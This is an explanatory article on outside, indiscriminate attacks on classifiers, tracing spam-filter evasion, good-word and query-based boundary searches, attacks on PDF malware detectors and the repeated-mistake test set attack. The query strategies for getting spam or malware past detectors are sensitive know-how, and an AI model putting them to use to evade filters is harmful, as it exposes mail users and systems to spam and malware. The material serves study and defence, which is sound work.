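# Black-Box and Indiscriminate Attacks on Classifiers, and What They Taught About Classifier Vulnerability

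## What is an outside, indiscriminate attack on a classifier?

A classifier is a model that assigns each input one label from a fixed set. For example, a spam filter labels each message as spam or legitimate, and a malware detector labels each program as harmful or harmless. In machine learning, engineers give a learning algorithm a large set of labelled examples instead of writing the rules by hand. The algorithm fits a formula that reproduces those labels and, ideally, labels new inputs correctly too.

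Some people who send inputs to a classifier want it to fail. A spammer earns money when a filter passes an advertisement, and a malware author needs the detector to label a virus as harmless. An attack comes from outside when the attacker cannot inspect the classifier's formula and can at most submit inputs and read the answers. It is indiscriminate when the attacker doesn't need any particular input to get through, only some member of a broad class. The ordinary bulk spammer fits both descriptions, and much of the research began with spam. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, dates its first seminal work to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to a message's wording could beat simple filters.

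### A filter with two features

Take a toy filter that uses only two numbers from each message: $x_1$, the count of sales words such as "prize", and $x_2$, the count of office words such as "meeting". Suppose that training has produced this formula:

$$z = x_1 - 0.5\,x_2 - 1, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The confidence score $p$ is the filter's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that the message is spam. The filter labels a message spam when $p$ is at least 0.5, which happens when $z$ is at least 0. A message with four sales words and two office words has $z = 2$ and $p = 0.88$, so it goes to the spam folder. The decision boundary separates the inputs that get one label from those that get the other. Here it is the straight line $x_1 = 1 + 0.5\,x_2$. An image classifier also has a decision boundary, but it takes thousands of input numbers and its boundary is usually curved.

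A loss is a number that measures how badly the score fits the true label. One common choice is $-\ln$ of the probability that the model gives to the true label, which is 0.13 for the message above. Training chooses the constants in the formula to make the total loss over the examples small. An attacker can leave the constants alone and change the input to make the loss grow. The attacker chooses the change using the gradient, which lists the rate at which the loss changes as each feature increases. For this message the entries are about −0.12 for sales words and +0.06 for office words, so deleting a sales word raises the loss roughly twice as fast as adding an office word. A spammer who prefers to keep the sales words can add five office words instead, which lowers $z$ to −0.5 and $p$ to 0.38, so the message reaches the inbox.

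This is a test-time attack, in which the attacker changes only the inputs to a finished model. An attack on training changes the formula the model learns. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) describes a spam filter that counts words, ignores their order and periodically retrains on new mail. A spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends the harmless "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The two messages contain the same words, so a filter that learns to pass the harmless one will also pass the spam. The plan fails if the filter does not retrain on the planted message before the campaign starts, whereas a test-time attack does not depend on retraining. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls test-time attacks "evasion" and training attacks "poisoning".

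### What the attacker can see

The spammer above needed the formula to compute the gradient. Researchers call that full or white-box access, and NIST defines it as knowledge of the training data, the model's architecture and its hyperparameters (the settings that govern training). Few outsiders have it. Analysts study it anyway, because a system that withstands an attacker who knows everything should withstand one who knows less. Black-box access covers the other cases in which the attacker can query the model. The toy filter shows how much the answers differ. Start from the message with four sales words and two office words, which is the seed (the correctly classified input from which an attacker starts), and try two small edits:

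| Access | Seed | One sales word fewer | One office word more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | the whole formula | computable without a query | computable without a query |
| Score | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Label-only | spam | spam | spam |
| None | no answer | no answer | no answer |

An attacker with score access can rank the two edits using three queries, which amounts to estimating the gradient from outside. With label-only access, the same three queries all return the same label. The attacker learns something only where the label flips, in this case at the fifth added office word, and has to find such a point before trying anything more sophisticated. Some services offer an intermediate level of access, returning scores for only the top few labels. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, distinguishes these from services that return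 a score for every label.

An attacker with no access to the classifier is in the hardest position. Suya and colleagues give the example of a malware author who wants to get past a victim's detector but cannot query it beforehand. Such an attacker can still try a transfer attack, which means training a substitute model, finding an attack that works on it, and sending the result in the hope that the hidden target makes the same mistake.

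The number of queries an attacker needs depends on what else the attacker knows. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) pointed out that an attacker with no idea of the boundary's shape may need a number of probes proportional to the size of the input space, while one who knows the learning algorithm may need only a few well-chosen ones. In the toy filter, someone who knows that the boundary is a straight line only has to find two points on it. Biggio and Roli object to the phrase "zero knowledge" because an attacker always knows what task the classifier performs and must have some idea of which changes could affect it. For example, if a detector classifies programs by what they do when they run, adding code that never runs won't change the result, however many queries the attacker makes.

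### Three axes

Most of the vocabulary for these attacks comes from Marco Barreno's group at Berkeley, which introduced it in 2006 and extended it in 2010. It sorts attacks along three axes.

The first is *influence*. A causative attack alters the training data. An exploratory attack leaves the training data alone and exploits mistakes the trained model already makes, perhaps after probing for them.

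The second is the type of *security violation*. An integrity attack gets the system to accept harmful inputs (false negatives, where "positive" means harmful). An availability attack makes the system useless to its legitimate users, usually by causing it to reject so many harmless inputs that they switch it off. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) later added privacy violations, in which the attacker extracts confidential information from the model's responses.

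The third axis, *specificity*, matters most here. A targeted attacker cares about one input or a small set of them. Barreno and colleagues wrote in 2006 that an indiscriminate attacker has a goal covering "a very general class of points, such as 'any false negative'". Their running example is a system that watches a computer network for break-ins. A targeted attacker needs the system to miss one of a few particular intrusions, while an indiscriminate attacker needs it to miss an intrusion, no matter which. Both papers treat this axis as a spectrum.

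The 2010 paper also turns the scheme into a game, which shows how the axes fit together. The defender picks a learning algorithm $H$, and the attacker picks a procedure $A$ for producing test inputs. Training on data $X$ yields a classifier $f = H(X)$. The attacker's procedure then generates a set $E$ of inputs $x$ with true labels $y$, using whatever it can find out about $X$ and $f$, and the defender pays

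$$\sum_{(x,y)\in E} C(x, f(x), y)$$

where $C$ is the cost of giving input $x$ the label $f(x)$ when the right label is $y$. The attacker's level of access determines how much $A$ can depend on $f$. Specificity determines the shape of $C$: a targeted attack concentrates the high costs on a few inputs, and an indiscriminate one spreads them over a great many.

Huang and colleagues observe that the known attacks on deployed spam filters tend to be exploratory integrity attacks, in which the sender disguises the words that mark a message as spam or adds innocent ones. In the indiscriminate version, the spammer doesn't care which message gets through. Barreno and colleagues describe a spammer who modifies several different campaigns to see which modifications get past the filter. They caution that the large number of trial messages may itself expose the spammer.

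### Any message, or any wrong label

An indiscriminate attack is different from an untargeted error, because "indiscriminate" describes which input gets through and "untargeted" describes which wrong label it gets. The difference is visible in SpamBayes, a popular statistical filter that the Berkeley group attacked in its experiments, because the filter has more than one wrong label to give. It labels each message spam, ham (legitimate) or unsure by comparing the message's score with two thresholds.

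A fraudster who has written one letter for one victim has a targeted input. If the victim reads the unsure folder, either wrong label ("unsure" or "ham") will do, so the error is untargeted. If the victim never opens that folder, only "ham" will do, so the error is targeted too. A bulk seller who has fifty versions of an advertisement and needs any one of them to arrive is indiscriminate in both cases, because the recipients' habits determine only whether the error has to be a particular one. A filter with just two labels has only one wrong label for each message, so the distinction between targeted and untargeted errors disappears, but the fraudster still needs a particular message to get through and the bulk seller does not.

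If a filter stops 95% of such messages, the fraudster with one letter gets through 5% of the time. If the bulk seller's fifty versions succeeded or failed independently, at least one would get through 92% of the time. Versions of a single advertisement resemble one another, so the true figure would be lower, but the bulk seller would still clearly be harder to stop than the fraudster.

Later papers often confuse the two ideas, mainly by using the same words for both. Biggio and Roli note that an influential 2016 paper by Papernot and colleagues called attacks "targeted" or "indiscriminate" according to the label the attacker wanted. They instead use "attack specificity" for which inputs the attacker wants misclassified and "error specificity" for which wrong label the attacker wants, but usage is still inconsistent. NIST calls an evasion attack targeted when the attacker selects the wrong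 label, and a few pages earlier it calls a poisoning attack targeted when the attacker selects the inputs. A reader who finds "untargeted" in a paper on image classifiers can assume that it refers to the label and that the experimenter, not the attacker, chose the image.

### What the attacker may change

Who chooses the starting input is part of a wider question about what the attacker is free to do. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) distinguish five kinds of attacker freedom and try to find a real situation for each.

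The tightest rule on the attacker is *indistinguishable perturbation*. The attacker receives a seed drawn at random from the data and may change it only in ways that no human could detect. In the familiar laboratory example, a researcher slightly alters a photograph's pixels so that a neural network changes its label while a person sees no difference. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a product or service whose attackers would have to obey this rule and found no compelling one. Papers often cite a stop sign that a self-driving car misreads, but a vandal with that aim can put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Gilmer and colleagues describe their scenarios as sketches, so their failure to find an example does not prove that no such attacker can exist.

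Under *content-preserving perturbation*, the seed is still fixed, but the attacker can make any change that keeps the content. Their example is a pirate who restreams a pay-per-view boxing match past an automatic copyright detector. The pirate can visibly crop the picture because the viewers are on the pirate's side and only want to watch the fight.

In the other three kinds, the attacker doesn't start from a fixed seed. With *non-suspicious input*, the attacker may submit anything that looks genuine to a human. Gilmer and colleagues imagine a group of people whose faces are on a blacklist and who want to get any one member past the cameras while guards watch for obvious masks. *Content-constrained input* must carry a payload but can otherwise look like anything. Spam, for example, must contain its advertisement, and malware must still run. *Unconstrained input* has neither restriction, so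 a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone through face recognition can show the camera anything.

An indiscriminate attacker almost always has one of these last three kinds of freedom. The spammer and the blacklisted group are both clear examples. Such an attacker may not need to craft anything, and can submit ordinary inputs until the classifier gets one wrong (the test set attack). Most laboratory work has assumed an attacker with much less freedom. Gilmer and colleagues counted well over fifty papers on defences in which the attacker starts from a randomly chosen input and may make only a small change to it.

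### Norms, budgets and success rates

Those papers need a way to say how small is small, and they use a norm, which is a measure of the size of a change. Write $\delta$ for the list of changes to each feature of the input. The two most common norms are

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, and the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single feature. Two changes with the same L2 norm can have very different L-infinity norms. In an image of 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255, changing every pixel by 1 gives an L2 norm of 100 and an L-infinity norm of 1. Changing a single pixel by 100 gives 100 for both norms.

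The perturbation budget, usually written $\epsilon$, is the largest norm that the rules of an experiment allow. An attacker with full access then looks for the change that does most damage within the budget:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y)$$

where $L$ is the loss, $x$ the seed and $y$ its true label. The share of test inputs that the classifier still labels correctly after such an attack is its robust accuracy. Since the search for the worst $\delta$ is only approximate, a weak search makes a classifier look more robust than it is. Nor do these norms track human perception well. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting a whole image sideways by one pixel is hard to notice and yet, for most images, large in any of the usual norms.

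Outside attackers also have a query budget, which limits the number of inputs they may submit to the target. Suya and colleagues explain that queries are limited because services cap the rate of requests or charge for them, and because many queries arouse suspicion. The limit can disappear when the attacker has the model on their own hardware, inside an encrypted enclave that hides the parameters but returns an output for every query.

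An attack's success rate is the share of seeds from which it produces an error within both budgets. Papers usually report only this rate and the number of queries used, and Suya and colleagues complain that the rate hides how much success varies from one seed to the next. The average is a fair guide for the fraudster with a single letter. But the bulk seller can drop every difficult seed and keep the easiest, so a low average is a poor guide to whether that attacker will get something through.

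## How were spam filters beaten from the outside?

In the early 2000s, bulk spammers were most likely to face a naive Bayes filter. During training, the filter counts how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. The logarithm of the ratio becomes the word's weight, which is positive for words more common in spam and negative for words more common in legitimate mail. The filter treats words as independent, so a message's score is a constant plus the sum of its words' weights, and the message goes to the spam folder if the score exceeds a threshold. Naive Bayes is therefore a linear classifier, like the two-feature filter above, and a spammer can beat it the same way, by adding words with negative weights.

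### Filter and spammer as players

Spammers were already altering messages to get past filters when *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described the contest as a game. The filter gains from right labels and loses from wrong ones, and it loses most when it blocks legitimate mail. The spammer gains when spam arrives but loses some of that gain with each change, because a heavily altered message no longer sells anything. The spammer's best move is the "minimum cost camouflage", the set of changes that gets the message labelled legitimate with the smallest loss. If even that loss is greater than the gain from delivery, the spammer changes nothing.

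For each incoming message, the filter then works out which spam messages a rational spammer would have turned into this one, and counts their probabilities toward classifying it as spam. A message becomes suspect if it only just passes and would fail without one of its good words.

Dalvi and colleagues tested spam filters on mail from a linguistics mailing list, with 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam. Ordinary naive Bayes missed 94 of the spam messages. When the spammer could add up to 20 words to each, it missed all 481. A filter designed to anticipate the spammer's changes missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. It did less well against a spammer who replaced words with synonyms, missing 164, while the ordinary filter missed 408.

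These figures depend on complete information, meaning that the spammer knows the filter's weights and the filter's designer knows the spammer's costs. Dalvi and colleagues thought this unlikely in practice, though they expected each side could make a rough guess. They also assumed that the spammer doesn't realise the filter has changed, which makes the figure of 93 look better than it should. When they let the two sides take turns responding to each other, with the spammer adding words, the filter's performance kept swinging between two levels. Words that spammers overused stopped counting as good, so spammers dropped them, and a round later the words counted as good again.

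### Good words

The following year Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, dropped the assumption that the spammer knows the filter's weights. They trained two filters, each with just under 290,000 features, on 500,000 Hotmail messages that users had labelled. One was naive Bayes. The other was a maximum entropy filter, which has the same logistic form as the two-feature filter above but fits its weights to the labels instead of computing them word by word. Lowd and Meek set the thresholds so that each filter wrongly blocked 10% of legitimate mail, then measured how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through.

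A passive attacker chooses the words without testing any. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because so much spam already contained them. Common English words helped, but it took about 850 to 2,100 of them. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) cited the work as evidence that random or common words were ineffective against naive Bayes. The passive method that worked compares a word's frequency in ordinary English with its frequency in spam, which is easy to collect, and picks the words with the highest ratio. This calculation is close to the one naive Bayes uses to compute its weights.

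An active attacker has a test account behind the filter, and so has label-only access. In 2004, John Graham-Cumming proposed that such an attacker send thousands of copies of a message, each with a few random words added, and note which ones arrive. If the filter blocks them all, the attacker learns very little. Lowd and Meek's attacker looks for the boundary first. The attacker turns a legitimate message into a known spam message one word at a time, first removing the words that the spam lacks and then adding the remaining words that it contains, and queries the filter after each change. At some step the label changes. The messages just before and after the change differ by a single word, so both are probably close to the boundary.

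Adding one good word to the barely-spam message is usually enough to flip its label, so the attacker can try every word in a dictionary and keep the ones that flip it. To find the strongest good words, the attacker first adds a spam word to the message, so that only a good word that outweighs it can flip the label.

| Attack | Naive Bayes: words added | Queries | Maximum entropy: words added | Queries |
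|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive, best word list | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| Active, first good words found | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Active, strongest good words | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

The passive row makes the attack look a little easier than it would be, because it uses the best word list for each filter, and a spammer who couldn't test anything wouldn't know which list to use. The best list against naive Bayes came from Reuters news articles and needed 112 words, but it needed 735 against the maximum entropy filter. The best list against maximum entropy came from old USENET posts and needed 257 words against naive Bayes.

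The maximum entropy filter was more accurate on ordinary mail, missing 31% less spam, but it took fewer words to get spam past it in both active attacks. It relied on a small number of very large weights, which an attacker can find by querying the filter. Whether 60,000 queries is too many depends on what the spammer stands to gain. Lowd and Meek thought 100,000 test messages would be reasonable for getting 10 million emails past a filter, while 10,000 might be too many if the filter guarded only 1,000 accounts.

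Lowd and Meek considered having the filter give random wrong answers, but an attacker can repeat queries and average out the noise. Frequent retraining was the only remedy they found effective. Under the strongest-word attack, naive Bayes blocked 87% less spam and maximum entropy blocked 99.9% less. After retraining on attacked messages, both filters blocked about as much as before the attack. But the experiment didn't let spammers respond to the retrained filters, and Lowd and Meek could only hope that in practice filters would be retrained faster than spammers could find new words.

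### The cheapest message that passes

A list of good words gets spam through, but the spammer may be changing more than necessary. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, turned the search for the least change into a mathematical problem. Let $s$ be the message that the spammer would most like to send. The cost of sending $x$ instead is

$$a(x) = \sum_i a_i\,|x_i - s_i|$$

where $a_i$ is the price of changing feature $i$ by one unit. The minimal adversarial cost is the smallest $a(x)$ among all the inputs that the classifier labels legitimate. The attacker starts with one spam input and one legitimate input, can query any other input, and sees only labels. The task is to find a passing input whose cost is within some factor $k$ of the minimum. A family of classifiers counts as vulnerable if the number of queries this takes grows only polynomially with the number of features and the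 length of the numbers involved.

To illustrate such a search, suppose a filter counts how often each of five words appears in a message, multiplies each count by a weight, and labels the message spam if the total exceeds 4.

| Word | prize | cheap | meeting | invoice | minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | +3 | +2 | −1 | −2 | −4 |

The spammer's message contains "prize" four times and "cheap" four times, so its total is 20 and must fall by 16 points. The spammer knows which words the filter counts but not their weights, the threshold or the total. The spammer wants to add as few words as possible, with a limit of 16, and will not delete sales words.

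The first five queries each add 16 copies of a different word. The filter still blocks the messages with extra "prize" and "cheap" but passes the other three, so the spammer knows that each of the three good words needs between 1 and 16 copies. Trying eight copies halves that range, and three more halvings leave a single number. For "minutes", the message passes with eight copies and then with four, but is blocked with two and then with three, so the minimum is four. The same search gives a minimum of eight copies for "invoice" and 16 for "meeting".

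That makes 5 + 3 × 4 = 17 queries. Each answer is the number of copies needed to lower the score by the same 16 points, so the three weights must be in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1, and the passing message with the fewest added words adds "minutes" four times. The spammer still can't tell whether the weights are −4, −2 and −1 or ten times as large, but this doesn't matter because multiplying all the weights and the threshold by ten wouldn't change any label.

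The search is short because the filter is linear. Each word has the same effect whatever else the message contains, so the spammer can measure it alone. Adding more of one word changes the label at most once, so the spammer can find where it changes by repeatedly halving the range. Lowd and Meek's method for continuous features uses the same kind of line search to estimate every weight, then changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost, since changing a weaker feature would achieve less at the same cost. They proved that an attacker can get within a factor of $1+\epsilon$ of the minimum cost, for any $\epsilon$ above zero, with polynomially many queries.

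Their own spam filters recorded only whether a word was present, so repeating "minutes" has no effect on them. The spammer has to combine different words, which makes the filter much harder to learn completely. Even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the label is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. A word with a tiny weight matters only if some combination of the other words brings the score almost exactly to the threshold. Looking for that combination amounts to checking whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total.

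A spammer doesn't need complete knowledge of the filter. If all changes count equally, Lowd and Meek's algorithm always finds a message that gets past the filter with at most twice the minimum number of changes. It starts from a legitimate message, which it treats as the spam message plus a long list of changes. It then undoes a change, or replaces two changes with one, whenever the resulting message still passes. It stops when neither step is possible.

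The algorithm never ends with more than twice the minimum number of changes. Suppose that the smallest set of changes that gets the message past the filter has $m$ changes, and that the algorithm has stopped with more than $2m$. Leave aside any changes that the two sets share. The $m$ changes together lower the score by at least the required amount $G$, so the best of them lowers it by at least $G/m$. Undoing any one of the algorithm's changes would get the message blocked, so the rest, of which there are at least $2m$, together lower the score by less than $G$. Some pair among them must then lower it by less than $G/m$. The message would still pass if the best of the $m$ changes replaced that pair, so the algorithm should not have stopped.

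In 1,000 trials against each filter, using a 23,000-word dictionary, the median attack changed 23 words and used 261,000 queries against naive Bayes, and changed 10 words and used 119,000 queries against maximum entropy. Using a list of the 1,000 most common words instead reduced the queries to 25,000 and 10,000 but required a few more changes. The worst result required 50% more changes than the minimum, well within the guarantee. These figures exclude the 16% of naive Bayes trials and 28% of maximum entropy trials in which the attacker never found a first boundary crossing.

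### Evasion without a map of the boundary

Lowd and Meek also described a classifier that is hard to evade. It labels only two inputs legitimate, and the attacker knows only the one that suits them less. Finding the other takes luck or an exponentially long search. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) showed in *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* that an attacker can avoid such a search even when the boundary isn't straight. It is enough for one of the two classes to be convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Linear filters meet this condition, and so do detectors that accept only what falls inside a sphere around normal behaviour.

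Suppose that the spam class is convex and that cost is the weighted sum of changes, as before. The inputs that the spammer can reach at cost $C$ or less form a diamond around the ideal message. With $D$ features, the diamond has $2D$ corners, each reached by changing one feature in one direction as far as $C$ allows. If the filter labels every corner spam, convexity implies that everything between the corners is spam too, so no change costing $C$ or less can pass. If a corner passes, the spammer has a message that works at cost $C$. At most $2D$ queries therefore show whether any message within cost $C$ can pass, and the spammer can then halve the range of possible costs and repeat.

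The spammer can also drop a feature as soon as another does better. In the five-word example, 16 copies of "prize" fail, as do 16 of "cheap", but 16 of "meeting" pass, so the spammer drops the first two words after three queries. Eight copies of "meeting" fail and eight of "invoice" pass. Four copies of "invoice" fail and four of "minutes" pass, but three and two copies of "minutes" both fail. The spammer finds the same message with the fewest added words in nine queries instead of 17, without learning the exact weight of "meeting" or "invoice".

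A refined version of this search needs on the order of $L + \sqrt{L}\,D$ queries, where $L$ is the number of halvings. Nelson and colleagues proved that any method guaranteed to succeed needs at least as many queries as the larger of $D$ and $L$. If a filter has 1,000 features and the attacker at first knows the minimum cost only to within a factor of 1,000, their upper bound for getting within 10% of the minimum is about 14,000 queries. Evading a convex classifier can take far fewer queries than copying it, because the number needed to reconstruct the boundary of a general convex class can grow exponentially with $D$.

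Evasion is harder when the legitimate class is convex. The passing input closest to the ideal message may then lie on a face of the diamond, where checking the corners will miss it. Nelson and colleagues' method for this case takes a random walk through the legitimate class and repeatedly cuts away the part that lies too far from the ideal message. It needs on the order of $D^5$ queries for each distance it tests. That is polynomial in the number of features, $D$, but with 1,000 features it comes to about $10^{15}$ queries, more than any spammer could send.

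The number of queries an attacker needs also depends on how distance is measured. Nelson and colleagues showed in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010), a longer version of the work, that minimising straight-line (L2) distance can take exponentially many queries when the spam class is convex. Their theorems assume that the filter stays fixed during the attack and that the attacker can submit any list of feature values. A real spammer has to write an email that produces those values, which can be difficult.

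### Would curved boundaries help?

Nelson and colleagues left open whether the same kind of search would work against support vector machines (SVMs). An SVM places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples on either side. With an RBF kernel, a common addition, it scores an input by its closeness to stored training examples, so the boundary can bend around clusters and neither class has to be convex. Neural networks can draw equally complicated boundaries. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) notes that earlier work on evasion had covered neither kind of classifier.

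In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and attacked it themselves. Biggio and Roli recount that their most aggressive attack got only 0.025% of malicious files past an SVM with an RBF kernel. For a while this gave some reason to hope that non-linear models would resist attack, though Šrndić and Laskov admitted that they could not rigorously explain the SVM's robustness. Biggio and Roli's group wondered what would happen if someone designed the attack for a non-linear classifier.

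In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which dates from 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), including Šrndić and Laskov, attacked linear SVMs, RBF SVMs and small neural networks that detected malicious PDFs from the counts of about 100 keywords. Removing an object from a PDF tends to break the file, but adding one is easy, so the attacker could only increase the counts. The attack makes one small change at a time, using the gradient to lower the classifier's score.

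An attacker with full knowledge of the model could almost always evade the linear SVM by adding 5 to 10 keywords, each time choosing the one with the most helpful weight. The RBF SVM was harder to evade, and the neural networks seemed much more robust. But the networks' scores were almost flat over large regions, so for most malicious files the gradient was close to zero and the attack stopped before making progress.

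Biggio and colleagues gave the attack another way to choose a direction, by rewarding it for resembling legitimate files:

$$\min_x \;\; \hat g(x) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k\!\left(\frac{x - x_i}{h}\right) \quad \text{subject to } d(x, x^0) \le d_{\max}$$

Here $\hat g$ is the classifier's score or the attacker's estimate of it, $x^0$ is the original malicious file, and $d_{\max}$ is the number of keywords the attacker may add. The $x_i$ are $n$ legitimate files. The value of $k$ is large when $x$ is close to one of them, and $h$ sets how close it must be. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight given to this resemblance. Against the linear SVM, the extra term only wasted changes. It helped a great deal against the neural networks, because it pulled files across the flat regions towards places where the score did fall, and it helped considerably against an RBF SVM.

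They then repeated the attacks without access to the trained model or its training data. The attacker collected 100 files, used the target to label them, trained a substitute model on those labels and followed the substitute's gradient instead. Without the resemblance term, the attack succeeded only slightly less often than with full knowledge. The attacker still knew which keywords the detector counted and what type of classifier it was, and drew the 100 files from the same collection as the detector's training data. Even so, the 100 labels replaced nearly everything that Dalvi and colleagues' spammer needed to know in advance. Biggio and Roli report that Šrndić and Laskov later used the same attack on non-linear PDF detectors and found them vulnerable after all.

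## How little does an attacker need if any mistake will do?

An attacker who doesn't care which input succeeds can use the test set attack, which means submitting ordinary inputs until the classifier gets one wrong and then sending that one repeatedly. Unlike the spammers and malware authors described so far, this attacker doesn't have to start with an input the classifier caught and find a change that gets it through. The attack takes no knowledge of machine learning. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of Not Hotdog, a phone app that judges whether a photograph shows a hot dog. Twitter users fooled it for fun, sometimes with props, such as a dachshund in a hot dog costume, but sometimes with a plain picture of a granola bar or a traffic cone.

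### The arithmetic of one repeated mistake

Engineers usually estimate a classifier's error rate on test inputs drawn independently from the same source as the training data. That estimate is a poor guide to the error rate when someone keeps sending the same input, because the repeats are not independent. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives this as one of two reasons why security research has to drop the usual assumptions. The other is that attackers can send unusual inputs.

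A year later, *A Research Agenda* (Goodfellow, 2019) gave a numerical example of the attack. The target is a classifier that mislabels 2% of images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The attacker may submit 10,000 inputs. Finding the first mistake takes 50 tries on average, and the attacker can use the other 9,950 submissions to repeat it, which makes the classifier wrong about 99.5% of the time.

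To derive the general formula, let $r$ be the error rate on ordinary inputs, $m$ the number of submissions and $W$ the average number of tries up to and including the first mistake. The attacker always uses one try. With probability $1-r$ the classifier gets it right, and the attacker is back at the start. So $W = 1 + (1-r)W$, which gives $W = 1/r$. If the attacker repeats the mistake from then on, the error rate under attack is

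$$\tilde r = \frac{m - 1/r}{m} = 1 - \frac{1}{rm}$$

Suppose the defender wants to hold the attacker to 5% with 10,000 submissions. Setting $\tilde r = 0.05$ gives $r = 1/9{,}500$, or about 0.01%. The classifier would have to make 190 times fewer mistakes than the one in the example.

Even that is too lenient, because the formula treats the average wait as if every attacker waited exactly that long. With one mistake in 9,500 inputs, about a third of attackers would find nothing in 10,000 tries. But about a tenth would find a mistake within the first 1,000 and could repeat it for the remaining 9,000 or more. Submission number $j$ produces an error if the attacker has found a mistake by then, which has probability $1-(1-r)^j$. Averaging over all the submissions gives

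$$\tilde r = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left[1-(1-r)^j\right] \approx 1 - \frac{1-e^{-rm}}{rm}$$

At $r = 1/9{,}500$ this comes to 38%, not 5%. Holding the attacker to 5% on average requires an error rate of about one in 97,000. The correction barely changes the original example, because the wait of 50 tries is short compared with 10,000.

For any $r$ above zero, the error rate under attack approaches 100% as the number of submissions grows. Training can't always push $r$ to zero, because some inputs are ambiguous, like a scrawled digit that could be a 4 or a 9. Goodfellow knew of no good estimate of the lowest achievable $r$ for CIFAR-10, but he thought that for many tasks it was well above one in 10,000.

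The formula rests on several assumptions. The attacker must be able to recognise a mistake, which requires seeing the classifier's answer and knowing the correct one. A spammer with a test account can do both. The rate $r$ must be the error rate on the attacker's own inputs, which for a spammer is the share of spam the filter misses, not its overall error rate. The classifier must always give the same answer to the same input and must not change during the attack. Failed attempts must carry no penalty beyond the submission itself, and nobody may step in to stop the attacker.

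Goodfellow gives one case in which the last assumption fails. An intruder wears patterned glasses, hoping that a face recognition system at a guarded entrance will misidentify the wearer as someone with access. Each failure may end in arrest, so a low error rate deters the intruder, unless the system is on sale and the intruder can buy a copy to test at home. A low error rate gives less protection to a detector of faked images. Someone who wants to damage a political cause can upload fakes from anonymous accounts, and many different images would serve. If the detector misses 1% of fakes, the first success takes 100 uploads on average, and the saboteur can then spread an image that the detector has passed as genuine.

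An attacker who needs a particular wrong label has a harder time. As a rough guide, Goodfellow divides $r$ by the number of classes. In the CIFAR-10 example, the wait rises from 50 tries to 500, and the error rate under attack is still about 95%. But a speech recogniser's possible outputs include every sentence, so an attacker would almost never come across a recording that it mistranscribes as one chosen sentence.

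### An average over seeds

Robust accuracy, the usual measure in papers on defences, is an average over seeds drawn at random. The corresponding failure rate is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)\neq y\}\right]$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the classifier $f$ is wrong and 0 if it is right, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over seeds. The attacker picks the worst change, but chance picks the seed. If the attacker picks the seed as well, a second maximum replaces the average:

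$$\max_{(x,y)}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)\neq y\}$$

This second quantity is 1 if even one available seed fails. A defence that raises average robust accuracy from 50% to 95% is a great improvement against the fraudster with a single letter, but it leaves the second quantity at 1.

Some defences make a classifier more vulnerable to the test set attack. Adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples computed against it as it learns, often lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, compared two CIFAR-10 classifiers. The one with standard training got 92.6% of unaltered photographs right, and the adversarially trained one got 80.2%. An attacker submitting unaltered photographs could therefore expect a mistake after about 14 tries against the first and five against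 the second. Gilmer and colleagues cite eleven papers whose defences raised the error rate on ordinary inputs.

### Picking the easiest seeds

The double maximum leaves out the queries needed to find a weak seed. Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019) counted these in *Hybrid Batch Attacks* for an attacker who has score access and a pool of photographs, and who wants a certain number of successes with as few queries as possible. For each seed, the attacker first computes an adversarial example against substitute models and submits it once. If it fails, the attacker can use more queries to improve it.

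The number of extra queries varied widely from one seed to the next. Suya and colleagues ran the attack on 100 images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and it took an average of 14,828 queries per image. Excluding three images on which the first submission worked, the tenth that needed the fewest queries took only 1,522 each. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding tenth took 51 queries each, against an average of 933.

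An attacker can only exploit this variation by guessing in advance which seeds will need few queries. Before making any queries, Suya and colleagues' method puts first the seeds whose adversarial examples fooled the most substitute models, and it breaks ties in favor of the examples that took the fewest steps to compute. The attacker submits one example per seed in that order. If this doesn't produce enough successes, the attacker re-ranks the remaining seeds using the scores the queries returned. When any wrong label will do, this ranking puts first the seeds whose correct label scores only slightly higher than the next label.

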